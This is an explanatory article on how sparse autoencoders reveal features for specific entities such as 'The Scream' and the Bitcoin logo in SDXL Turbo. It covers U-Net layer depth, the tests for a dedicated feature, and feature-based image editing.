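# Features for specific artworks, logos, landmarks and characters in text-to-image diffusion models

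## Image generators, features and sparse autoencoders

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI systems, found a feature for a single painting, Edvard Munch's "The Scream", in a fairly early part of one such model, SDXL Turbo. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* reports that they had expected only general features there, on the level of "human face".

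A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations, the numbers it computes at one place inside it for a given input. Researchers can measure how strongly an input's activations point in that direction. They can also push the activations along it and watch the picture change, which they call steering. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that learns from the activations of the first. An entity is one particular thing with a name, such as "The Scream", a logo, a building, a character or a person. General concepts, such as "face", "dog" and "red", apply to many different images. Whether a feature for an entity is unexpected early in an image generator depends on what the generator does first and what it does later, and on how reliable the SAE's findings are.

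### From noise to image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail too fine to notice, and that earlier diffusion models used a lot of computation to model it. So they split the job between two networks. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and to turn that grid back into an image that looks the same. The diffusion model works only on the compressed grid. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, describe a larger version of Stable Diffusion that represents an image of roughly 1024 by 1024 pixels as a 128 by 128 grid.

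A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes a compressed image, picks a random step number t between 1 and a maximum T (1,000 for SDXL), and mixes in random noise, adding more for higher t. The network N receives the noisy grid x, the step number t and the encoded prompt c, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise ε and the prediction, ‖ε − N(x, t, c)‖².

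*A-STAR* (2023) outlines how a diffusion model generates an image. The model encodes the prompt and draws a grid of pure noise. It then runs the network over the grid repeatedly, removing some of the noise on each pass, or denoising step, and decodes the clean grid into pixels. Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for their comparison pictures. SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, needs between one and four to produce a usable picture.

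A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, about one for each word or piece of a word (a token). SDXL has two text encoders, both of the CLIP type, which is trained to match captions with images. The image network takes in these vectors at its cross-attention layers, where each position in the grid computes a query vector from its own activation, and each prompt token supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes the weighted sum of the values to that position. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The token "cat" gets a high weight at positions where a cat is forming, and *A-STAR* shows maps of these weights with the right areas highlighted for "cat" and "bird". Self-attention layers run the same computation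 with keys and values from the image itself, so that distant parts of the picture can influence one another.

### Two layouts

SDXL's denoising network is a U-Net. Its down path shrinks the grid in stages while lengthening the vector at each position, a bottleneck processes the smallest grid, and an up path enlarges the grid again. The network contains 11 transformer blocks, each made up of self-attention, cross-attention and fully connected layers. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four of these blocks: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. The names give each block's position, counting from zero, so down.2.1 is the second transformer block in the third stage of the down path. In SDXL Turbo, this block processes the image as a 16 by 16 grid of patches, with a vector of 1,280 numbers for each patch. Each block computes an update and adds it to its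 input, and the SAEs decompose that update.

Goodfire looked at down.2.1, the fourth of the 11 blocks. The blocks differ in size because Podell and colleagues used no transformer layers at the largest grid size, two per block at the next size and ten per block at the smallest. "Fairly early" is a fair description of down.2.1, but 24 of the network's 70 cross-attention layers have already processed the prompt by the end of it.

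Newer generators have mostly replaced the U-Net with a transformer, a shift described in *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed grid into patches, treats each patch as a token, and sends the tokens through a long stack of blocks of the same shape, without the U-Net's narrowing and widening. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) explains that the Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX models also put the prompt's tokens into the stack, with separate weights for text and image tokens. The two kinds of token attend to one another directly, without a separate cross-attention layer. FLUX.1, with 12 billion parameters, starts with these "double" blocks and continues with "single" blocks, in which text and image tokens share weights. Depth in such a model is a block's position in the stack. Surkov and colleagues concentrated on layer 18 of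 FLUX.1, as did *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025), which places that layer about halfway through the model by parameter count.

### Two meanings of "early"

Writers on diffusion models use "early" for both layers and denoising steps, so the two are easy to confuse. Each step runs the whole network, from the first layer to the last, so early and late layers are both active at every step. In a 50-step run, for example, down.2.1 runs 50 times, and the last block of the up path runs once before down.2.1 runs again.

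Researchers generally agree that diffusion models settle the broad layout of a picture in the early steps and the detail in later ones. Surkov and colleagues saw a similar order across the layers of SDXL Turbo, with composition coming before material and style. Their one-step setting had no early or late steps in which such an order could appear. Goodfire's surprise was also about layer depth, since it had not expected something as specific as "The Scream" so near the start of the network.

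SAEs trained only on activations from one-step generation seem to transfer well to longer runs. Those of Surkov and colleagues still reconstructed activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and across a 20-step run of the ordinary SDXL model, and after the first few steps the set of active features changed little from one step to the next. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run, and a linear prediction from each point accounted for 67% of the variance at the points that followed. Much of what a layer holds at one step is therefore carried over from earlier steps. New content enters in the remaining third, and a dictionary trained on a single step can't show when it appeared, so Yeung and colleagues train theirs on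 whole runs.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

Looking for "The Scream" in a single neuron, one of the 1,280 numbers, tends to fail because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons.

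A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Surkov and colleagues cite a geometric result that a space of d dimensions holds at least exp(dδ²/8) directions of which no two overlap by more than δ, where an overlap of 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. For 1,280 dimensions, this gives about 22,000 directions with an allowed overlap of 0.25 and about 1.8 million with 0.3. Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other when many are active at once, so representing features this way works if any one image needs only a few of them.

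Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that neurons can mix meanings even when there are enough neurons for each meaning to have its own, and that an SAE can return readable features from a network without superposition. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises its knowledge.

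### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to write each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the features up again in those proportions:

s = ReLU(TopK(E(h − b) + c))

h′ = Ds + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, s is the list of strengths, and h′ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of D is one feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries of the list and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any remaining negative values. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖h − h′‖² small, without specifying in advance which features to find.

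A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a patch has only four neurons, and that the dictionary holds six features, among them these:

- "face" = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)
- "orange sky" = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "railing" = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

The patch's activation is (1.9, 3.5, 2.2, 0.8). With k = 3, the encoder gives "face" a strength of 3, "orange sky" 2, "railing" 1, and the other three features 0. The decoder returns 3 × "face" + 2 × "orange sky" + 1 × "railing" = (1.8, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.02. The second neuron is high, at 3.5, because of the face and the sky together, and nobody could tell from that number alone which was present. If k were 2, the encoder would also set "railing" to 0, and the error would rise to 1.02.

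If many images in the SAE's training set show the same painting, this mix of face, sky and railing will recur in the same proportions. A seventh feature pointing along (1.8, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8) could then replace three features with one, leaving room for two others to represent other content. Because the SAE is trained to use few features, training favors learning this one even if the image generator only represents a face, a sky and a railing. This is the main reason for caution about entity features. They may reflect how the generator stores a painting, or they may only help the SAE use fewer features, and a list of features is not enough to tell which.

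The choice of k and dictionary size affects which features an SAE can find. Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million captions, which gave 384 million patch vectors per block, and trained dictionaries of 5,120 features, four times the length of the vector. They began with k = 10 and later preferred k = 160, because reconstruction error falls as k grows. Older SAEs penalize the sum of the feature strengths instead of fixing k, which also makes every strength too low. Another family of SAEs learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

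One weakness of TopK is that it allots as many features to a patch of blank wall as to a crowded patch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of n activations, they keep the n × k largest feature strengths, so some activations can have more features than others. If the batch were one image of 256 patches with k = 10, the 2,560 strengths kept might include two from a patch of sky and 40 from a patch with a face. When the trained SAE is used, a fixed threshold replaces this rule so that the result for one image does not depend on the others in the batch. In their tests on language models, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80. Goodfire's SAE uses BatchTopK.

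Some features in a dictionary never fire. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million training examples. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to help reconstruct the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this revives almost all of them, and Surkov and colleagues ended with no dead features. The remedy was not enough on FLUX.1, where Shabalin and colleagues found more than 99% of their features dead and fewer than 1,000 alive, because a handful of dimensions held most of the variance in the activations. Rescaling the dimensions before training brought the dead share below 30%. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore be a poor guide to how many entities it can represent.

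Another problem, feature splitting, affects live features. As a dictionary grows, several narrow features often replace one broad one. Goodfire's SAE has no feature for a whole cat's head, but it has at least nine for parts and styles of one, such as eyes, close-ups and the fur around the face. Painting with only the strongest of these produced an odd creature, not a cat. It is a little strange that "The Scream" has its own feature in this dictionary and a cat's head does not, although a cat's head varies far more from picture to picture than the painting does.

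In absorption, the reverse of splitting, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a broad one should cover, and the broad one fails to fire on them. For example, a "face" feature might fail to fire on "The Scream". Barez and colleagues also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and that rare and context-dependent features are the least stable. Features for entities are probably among these, so a second training run is a worthwhile check that takes little extra work. These problems should apply with little change to transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

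### Three tests for a dedicated feature

A feature is dedicated to an entity, such as "The Scream", if it meets three conditions. It must be specific, meaning that it fires on little besides the entity, and sensitive, meaning that it fires on most images of the entity. It must also have a causal effect, so that adding the feature during generation produces the entity and removing the feature removes it. A picture of the painting beside a feature's number shows only that the two are related.

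These can come apart. Take 10,000 images, of which 100 show "The Scream", and four features. The counts are invented.

| Feature | Fires on "The Scream" (of 100) | Fires on other images (of 9,900) | Adding it produces the painting (of 50 tries) | Removing it takes the painting away (of 50 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of the figure's head | 40 | 2 | 44 | 12 |
| Any anguished face | 95 | 900 | 2 | 30 |
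| Bystander | 96 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dedicated feature | 94 | 5 | 46 | 41 |

The close-up feature is specific, since 40 of the 42 images it fires on show "The Scream", but it misses 60 of the 100 images of the painting. The anguished-face feature fires on nearly all 100 but represents a general concept, because fewer than one in ten of the images it fires on show the painting. This would be easy to miss, because the feature fires on only 9% of the other images and its strongest examples could well all show the painting. For rare entities, the share of a feature's firings that are on the entity is therefore the measure that matters. The bystander feature fires on most images of the painting and few others, but it has no effect because later layers don't use it. It may be a by-product of some other computation.

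Surkov and colleagues ran versions of all three tests on SDXL Turbo, for features in general. To test specificity, they randomly sampled ten images from the top 5% that activated a feature and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were. At down.2.1 the average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for single neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. A feature for one painting should score close to 0.89. But the test covers only the images with the strongest responses, so the anguished-face feature would have passed.

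To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature, found the 100 prompts closest to that caption, and generated images from them. On average, a feature fired somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of images from random prompts, though the rate varied widely between features. When only activations covering more than 30% of the image counted, the average fell to 27%. Vague captions may explain part of the shortfall. Features for specific entities have an advantage here, because a caption like "The Scream" would pick out the right prompts much better than "Upper body clothing and attire", one of GPT-4o's actual captions.

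To test for causal effect, they left the prompt empty, switched off every other feature in the block and turned one on. The resulting images matched the feature's caption almost as well as the images that had activated the feature most strongly (CLIP scores of 0.19 and 0.21, against 0.12 for random images). This is good evidence that features at down.2.1 steer the image, but the scores are averages over thousands of features and don't show how well any particular one works.

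The result of the causal test also depends on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime-style feature in FLUX.1 that changed the image when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect when it was "A person". A feature for a painting could similarly fail on a prompt about a kitchen and succeed on one about an art gallery, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Removal is even harder to interpret. Subtracting the feature for "The Scream" at down.2.1 leaves the title in the prompt, and the 46 cross-attention layers that follow can reintroduce the painting.

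## The Scream, Bitcoin and Buzz Lightyear in SDXL Turbo

Goodfire found features for specific entities while building Paint With Ember, a drawing tool for SDXL Turbo. Users paint on a grid instead of describing a scene in words. If they paint "dog" onto a few patches, the tool adds a mixture of dog features to the activations there, and the model generates a picture around them. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder to supply the features, released it with the tool in 2025 and published a write-up of the features it contained. The company devotes two paragraphs of the write-up to entity features and reports no experiment designed to test them.

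### The dictionary

The SAE reads block down.2.1, where SDXL Turbo represents the image as a 16 by 16 grid of patches. A finished picture is 512 pixels wide, so each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels. Goodfire made the dictionary eight times as long as the 1,280-number vector for each patch, which gives 10,240 features, and allowed an average of ten active features per patch (k = 10). It tried values of k from 10 to 48 and dictionaries from 4 to 16 times the vector's length, and this combination gave the best measurements and the best-looking results.

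Ten was the lowest k in that range. When an SAE can use only ten features per patch, training strongly favors learning a single feature for a whole painting. With 48, the SAE could easily reconstruct the painting from more general features. Goodfire doesn't report whether the SAEs with higher k also had a feature for "The Scream", which would help show whether the feature reflects SDXL Turbo or the SAE's settings.

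A dictionary of this kind also misses part of what the block computes. On the same block, the 5,120-feature SAE of Surkov and colleagues explained 74% of the variance in the activations with k = 10 and 79% with k = 20. A dictionary of 10,240 features probably does somewhat better than 74%, but it will still miss a fair amount of information.

### How each feature got a picture and a label

To show what a feature does, Goodfire gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, steered it towards the feature at down.2.1 and ran one denoising step. It made three such pictures per feature, each from different starting noise, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that can read images, write a label for them. It then placed the features on a map, with similar ones close together and regions for architecture, hats, text, facial features and vehicles. Visitors can search the map by label.

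The technique for making the pictures came from an earlier project, as Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, their project page. In their version, the output of the block at every patch becomes

out = in + γkμf

where "in" is the activation that enters the block, f is the feature's direction, μ is the feature's average strength when it fires, and γ is a dial that they normally set to 1. The factor k makes up for all the other features, which they have switched off. With k = 10, the feature therefore runs at ten times its usual strength in all 256 patches at once. Goodfire doesn't give its own settings, but if they were similar, the pictures show what a feature does under much more pressure than it would meet in ordinary use.

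These pictures are informative because the prompt is empty, so none of the 46 cross-attention layers after down.2.1 can get the words "The Scream" from it. If the painting still appears, the feature's direction must specify it well enough for the rest of the network to draw it. A general feature for anguished faces should produce some other anguished face.

A painting may be an easy case, however. With the starting noise that Surkov and colleagues used, an empty prompt without steering already produced something like a landscape painting in green and brown. SDXL Turbo might need less steering to turn that into a Munch than into a flat logo, and in this respect the Bitcoin feature is more convincing than the one for The Scream.

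The labels are weaker evidence than the pictures, because Claude saw only images produced by steering with a feature, not images on which the feature had fired. Goodfire found that feature 770 fires only in the four corners of an image and feature 6214 only along the top edge, whatever the image shows. These features seem to help the model keep track of where each patch is. Surkov and colleagues could predict a patch's position from the input to this block with about 98% accuracy, although SDXL Turbo has no built-in position signal. Steering with such a feature still produces a picture, which Claude then labels, but Goodfire warns that the result is often meaningless or misleading.

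Surkov and colleagues instead captioned features using images that activated them. They showed GPT-4o five unrelated images, then a series with steadily rising activation, and finally the five images with the strongest activation, plus copies of those five with the inactive regions masked out. GPT-4o captioned feature 2 "Architectural Landmarks and Monumental Buildings", but the two example prompts they print for it, drawn at random from the top 5% of activating images, are both "The Taj Mahal, or a white marble building in India." Those two examples alone would suggest a Taj Mahal feature. Similarly, feature 5114 has a caption about sneakers in general, but both of its example prompts are about black and white Converse sneakers.

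A feature for formal interiors might likewise respond most strongly to the Oval Office. Steering with it at many times its normal strength pushes the activations towards the most extreme case of what it represents, so the picture would show the Oval Office even though the feature also fires on embassies and hotel lobbies.

### The four features against the three tests

Goodfire reports "several" features for surprisingly specific things, without giving a count, and offers one example each of a work of art, a logo, a location and a character. The examples come from a dictionary of 10,240 features, and people browsing a map that size tend to stop at things they recognize.

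The smaller dictionary gives a rough idea of how common such features could be. Surkov and colleagues list GPT-4o's captions for the dictionary's first ten and last ten features, which are effectively a random sample because training starts from random values. The captions include luxury kitchens, brooches, eyewear, indoor plants and yarn, but no named entity. This only rules out rates above roughly 14%. If one feature in a hundred were for an entity, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 82% of the time. GPT-4o may also have missed some entities, since its instructions were to identify what most of the images had in common.

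The three pictures per feature are evidence that adding the feature causes the entity to appear, but three is a small sample. Even if all three showed Buzz Lightyear, the feature's true success rate could be as low as 37%, since a feature with that rate would still succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. Goodfire reports no attempt to remove an entity by subtracting its feature.

An example from the same block suggests that removing a concept would be harder than adding one. Surkov and colleagues generated a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, then subtracted single features at six times their strength in that picture, which pushed the model away from each feature rather than just switching it off. Subtracting one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and subtracting another removed the umbrellas and tents, none of which were in the prompt.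 Subtracting the feature for the tuxedo, which was in the prompt, only changed the type of suit. If "The Scream" behaved like the tuxedo, subtracting its feature would leave some other version of a screaming figure.

Goodfire reports neither a false-positive rate nor the share of pictures of an entity on which its feature fires, so the features' specificity and sensitivity are unknown. The most useful test images would be near misses. For "The Scream", these could include Munch's "Despair" and "Anxiety", which have the same railing under a similar red sky. For the Bitcoin logo, they could be gold coins with a dollar sign, and for Buzz Lightyear, other toy astronauts. A dedicated feature should fire on almost none of these.

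The dictionary also contains a separate feature for the pose in "The Scream". Feature 4045 stands for "putting hands on one's face in distress", as Munch's figure does. Goodfire tried it on various subjects and found that it adapts to them, as a feature for a general concept should. A monkey raises its paws to its face, and a Minecraft character lifts its block-shaped arms. This suggests another way to test the feature for "The Scream", which is to add it to a photograph of a monkey. If the result is a distressed monkey, the feature represents the pose, but if Munch's figure or sky appears, it represents more than that.

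It would also help to know whether both features fire on the painting. If they do, the model (or at least the SAE) represents "The Scream" as a distressed figure plus something specific to the painting. If only the painting's feature fires, it has probably absorbed the general one in this case. Goodfire has put the SAE on Hugging Face, so other researchers could run these comparisons with a few hundred generated images.

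### How early is down.2.1?

Goodfire had expected later layers to refine the general features of down.2.1 into specific ones. How surprising its finding is depends partly on what the network has done by that block. The count below uses the number of transformer layers per block at each grid size, from Podell and colleagues, and SDXL's standard layout of two blocks per size on the way down and three on the way up.

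| Part of the network | Transformer layers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First two blocks of the down path | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| down.2.0 | 10 | 14 |
| down.2.1 | 10 | 24 |
| mid.0 | 10 | 34 |
| up.0.0, up.0.1 and up.0.2 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 64 |
| Last three blocks of the up path | 3 × 2 = 6 | 70 |

Each of these layers contains one cross-attention layer, so SDXL attends to the prompt 14 times before down.2.1 and another ten times inside it. The text encoders finish before the first of these layers runs, so their encoding of the words "The Scream" is available from the start. The architecture therefore allows down.2.1 to represent a specific entity, but Goodfire expected that the model would not yet use that information.

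This block may have features for specific entities because it affects composition, which is most of what makes some entities recognizable. When Surkov and colleagues switched off the block's contribution, the picture's whole composition changed, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. "The Scream" always has one figure in front of a diagonal railing under an orange sky, the Oval Office has a desk in front of three tall windows, and the Bitcoin logo is a single letter on a disc. A grid of 16 by 16 patches is fine enough to represent all of these, and a block that lays out the picture could hardly lay out "The Scream" without information about which painting it was. On this account, the entity features fit well with a model that works from coarse to fine. Buzz Lightyear fits a little less well because he appears in many poses, though his bulky white suit gives him much the same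 outline in most of them.

### People get their identity later

Portraits of two presidents, by contrast, can have the same layout, including the flag in the background. Goodfire noticed that when a prompt names a specific person, SDXL Turbo uses generic "human face" features at down.2.1, and later cross-attention layers add the details that make the face look like that person. Goodfire gives no numbers for this and doesn't say which people it tried.

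An independent experiment supports this. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which SDXL takes particular kinds of information from the prompt. Normally, all 70 cross-attention layers receive the same encoded prompt. The researchers gave a few neighboring layers a different one, so that, for example, five layers got "dog" while the rest got "Snoopy". They moved this window of layers through the network, generated pictures at each position, and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the original prompt. The match dropped most when the window covered the layers that had been supplying Snoopy.

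They did this for three kinds of content:

- "Objects" were R2-D2, Snoopy, the clownfish Nemo and an ordinary cat, with "robot", "dog", "fish" and "dog" as the replacements.
- "Facts" were the President of the United States and the British monarch, with "Joe Biden" and "Prince Charles" as the replacements. Here they looked for the window that brought the picture closest to the new prompt.
- "Style" meant the styles of painters such as Van Gogh and Monet, with "a painting" as the replacement.

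In SDXL, a window of five layers starting at layer 15 controlled the objects, and the window for facts and style started at layer 45. If the layers are counted in the order the network runs them, layers 15 to 19 are in down.2.1, and layer 45 is in up.0.1, a block better known for color and texture. So the layers that control Snoopy seem to be at about the depth where Goodfire found Buzz Lightyear, and those that control which president appears seem to be some 30 layers later. Basu and colleagues also asked five people to compare pictures from before and after the replacement, across four models, and these people confirmed the change in 93% of cases.

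The match is encouraging, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare characters with people. Its objects include a plain cat, and its scores are averages, so it may only show that layers at this depth in SDXL determine what kind of thing is drawn, with characters counting as kinds of thing. Averages can also hide differences between entities. In DeepFloyd, another image generator in the study, the location depended on the prompt, with the monarch controlled from layer 6 and the president from layer 12. Basu and colleagues also tested SDXL rather than its distilled version, but this is probably a minor problem. They found nearly the same locations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in OpenJourney, a version of it trained further on other images, which suggests that further training doesn't move them much.

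"The Scream" is hard to place in this division because it is both a thing and an example of Munch's style. If paintings follow the same pattern, down.2.1 would supply the figure, the railing and the sky, and the brushwork would come from the prompt at around layer 45. The picture that Goodfire generated from an empty prompt should then have the right composition but only roughly the right brushwork. Comparing it with a picture generated from the painting's title would be an easy way to check.

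Another weakness of the claim about faces is that the activations could identify a person even if the SAE has no feature for that person. If SAEs on this block leave something like a quarter of the variance unexplained, the difference between two faces could easily be in that part, since it is small compared with the difference between a face and a tree. A simple classifier could test this if it were trained on the raw activations at down.2.1 to predict which of, say, 50 people the prompt named. If it succeeded, the activations would already contain the person's identity at this depth, and the SAE would have failed to capture it. The window experiment would still show that the later layers have the larger effect on who appears in the picture.

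### Distinctive or frequent?

Goodfire suggests that a concept gets its own feature if it is distinctive enough or appears often enough in the training data of SDXL Turbo "and/or our SAE". Distinctiveness, frequency in the model's training data and frequency in the SAE's training data are quite different possible explanations.

SDXL's training data must include an entity often enough for the model to learn to draw it, and the SAE's training activations must include it often enough to make a feature worthwhile. A painting that SDXL draws perfectly will get no feature if the SAE's training set never includes it. If SDXL can't draw a painting, adding more prompts with its title won't help, because the SAE will only get activations for a generic picture.

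No figures are available for how often any of the four entities appeared in the training data of SDXL or of Goodfire's SAE. Podell and colleagues trained SDXL on what they call an internal dataset, and they describe only the sizes of its images. The first stage alone ran for 600,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 1.2 billion images including repeats, and the number that showed "The Scream" is unknown. Goodfire doesn't say in its write-up what data it used to train the SAE. Surkov and colleagues used captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written descriptions of web images, most of which are as plain as "Two blue folders filled with dividers." If Goodfire did the same, an entity could enter the SAE's training set only when a caption named it or happened to evoke it.

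To separate the effect of the SAE's training data from that of SDXL's, one could train several SAEs on different mixtures of prompts while leaving SDXL Turbo unchanged. If the feature for "The Scream" appeared or disappeared depending on the share of prompts about Munch, the SAE's data would be enough to explain it. We would then learn no more about SDXL's training data from the feature than from prompting the model to draw the painting. Studies that counted examples are a better guide than this one to how many a feature needs.

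Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Cats are surely far more common than "The Scream" in any large collection of web images, but the dictionary has no single feature for a cat's head. Famous politicians must be at least as common as the Oval Office, but according to Goodfire they get generic faces.

The model does represent cats' heads, but the SAE spreads them over at least nine narrower features. Goodfire recovered a whole head with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that finds groups of features that tend to fire together within a picture. It starts from a table V of feature strengths, with 256 rows for the patches and 10,240 columns for the features, and looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

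V ≈ WH

With N groups, H has N rows. Each row is a mixture of features in fixed proportions, and W gives the amount of each mixture in each patch. Goodfire found that three to eight groups usually split a picture into the parts a person would want to paint with. In a picture of a cat, one group corresponded to the head, and painting with that mixture produced a proper cat's head. For "The Scream", a single feature seems to be enough.

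The likely difference is how much the pictures vary. Reproductions of "The Scream" are nearly the same picture, and cats come in many colors, breeds and poses. This has a simple mathematical side. Take the activations from many pictures of one thing, scale each to length 1, and let c be the average similarity between two of them, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. The direction of their average then accounts for at least a share c of their total squared length. If c were 0.9 for the painting, one feature could rebuild at least 90% of it. If c were 0.3 for cats' heads, a single feature might manage little more than 30%, and the SAE would do better with several features, each for a group of cats that look alike. (Both values are invented.)

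An SAE gains little from a new feature if its existing ones already reconstruct the entity well, so low variation isn't enough to earn an entity its own feature. "Distinctive" therefore seems to involve two properties, which Goodfire doesn't separate. Pictures of the entity must resemble one another, and they must differ from other pictures in a way that general features don't capture. Cats' heads don't meet the first condition. A politician's face probably doesn't meet the second, at least at down.2.1, since a handful of features for faces, suits and microphones would reconstruct most of what the block represents. "The Scream" and the Bitcoin logo should meet both. If this is right, a character who always wears the same mask, such as Darth Vader, should have a feature at this depth even though an equally famous actor does not.

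Which features are found also depends on the kind of SAE. Goodfire would have preferred a single feature for cats' heads, and mentions Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, as a possible remedy for splitting. The small dictionaries have room only for broad features, so such an SAE might well learn "cat's head" in a small dictionary and the nine narrower features in larger ones. With the same design, "The Scream" might appear only in the largest dictionary, or be split into a distressed figure and a red sky, even though SDXL Turbo itself hadn't changed.

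## Coarse and fine content across the blocks of Stable Diffusion

Goodfire expected later blocks of SDXL Turbo to refine the general features of down.2.1 into specific ones. A feature can be general because it affects the whole picture, as the layout of a portrait does, or because it applies to many things, as "dog" applies to many animals. Researchers studying the blocks of Stable Diffusion have mostly measured how much of the picture a feature affects, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about how many things a feature applies to.

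### Composition, detail and style

Surkov and colleagues chose their four blocks by switching off each of the 11 in turn and comparing the images for five prompts. Down.2.1 controlled the composition. Up.0.1 seemed to provide most of the color and texture, and up.0.0 added local details while leaving the composition mostly intact. They found the effect of mid.0 hard to describe. SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, and Surkov and colleagues added the name "detail" for up.0.0.

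The strongest features in the picture of the sloth professor fit these names. At down.2.1, several match phrases in the prompt, such as "wearing a tuxedo" and "party". At up.0.0, there are features for suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. At up.0.1, there are features for shadows, glowing lights and animal hair. Many features at mid.0 depend on position. One fires on the left part of faces, and another on the left border of the main object.

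To measure how local the features are, the researchers strengthened them one at a time and recorded how much the pixels changed, on a scale from 0 to 765. At up.0.1, the average change was 69 inside the region where the feature had been active and 22 outside it. At down.2.1, it was 101 inside and 79 outside, so a feature there alters nearly the whole picture, wherever it happens to be active. (The caption of their table gives the two columns in the opposite order, but their text only makes sense with this one.)

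Reconstruction errors at down.2.1 also change the picture more than errors at the other three blocks. With k = 10, replacing the block's real update with the SAE's reconstruction changes the picture by 0.26 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look (0 means identical), compared with about 0.15 at the other blocks. This happens even though the SAE reconstructs down.2.1 better than the others, where it explains only 59% to 67% of the variance.

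All this concerns how much of the picture a feature affects. The CLIP-based specificity score comes closest to measuring how many things a feature applies to. It is 0.76 at down.2.1, 0.70 at mid.0, 0.74 at up.0.0 and 0.73 at up.0.1. If features became more specific in later blocks, the score should rise, but it is roughly flat and highest at the earliest block. However, CLIP compares whole images, so a feature for one particular kind of collar would get a low score if the people wearing it looked different. The scores are therefore only weak evidence against a trend towards specificity.

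### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test whether features carry the visual difference between two pictures. One of its pairs of prompts is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same sentence with a pig. The procedure has five steps:

1. SDXL Turbo generates both pictures from the same starting noise, in its four-step mode, while the SAEs record the features at all four blocks.
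2. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, marks the area of the bunny in one picture and of the pig in the other.
3. Each feature gets a score, p/P − b/B. Here p is the feature's average strength within the pig, P is the sum of these averages over all features, and b and B are the same quantities for the bunny.
4. SDXL Turbo generates the bunny again, but with the highest-scoring features added where the pig was and the lowest-scoring ones subtracted where the bunny was.
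5. LPIPS measures how far the new picture is from the original bunny, and CLIP measures how well it matches the prompt about the pig.

A good edit matches the new prompt closely and changes little else. The benchmark has 296 pairs in nine edit categories, adapted from PIEBench, an older image-editing benchmark. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and dropped those where SDXL Turbo had left something out or Grounded SAM2 had marked the wrong area. They also adjusted the procedure to the category, for example by spreading the features evenly over the whole picture for a change of style.

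They compared the SAE features with two baselines. The first transfers single neurons from the fully connected layers, which contain 51,200 neurons per block. The second, a form of activation steering, adds the block's entire update for the pig and subtracts its entire update for the bunny.

For the same amount of change to the picture, edits with SAE features matched the new prompt better than either baseline in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object. When the researchers tried to remove a laptop from a lion's table, the laptop reappeared elsewhere in the picture, a failure they report as common. Steering also did well, and the more SAE features they transferred, the closer the results came to those of steering. The SAE's advantage seems to be in small, selective edits.

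Most of the features selected for changes of color, material, background and style came from up.0.1. For the other five categories of edit (changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing its content or pose), most came from up.0.0. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1, although down.2.1 had the strongest effect on composition when the researchers edited pictures by hand.

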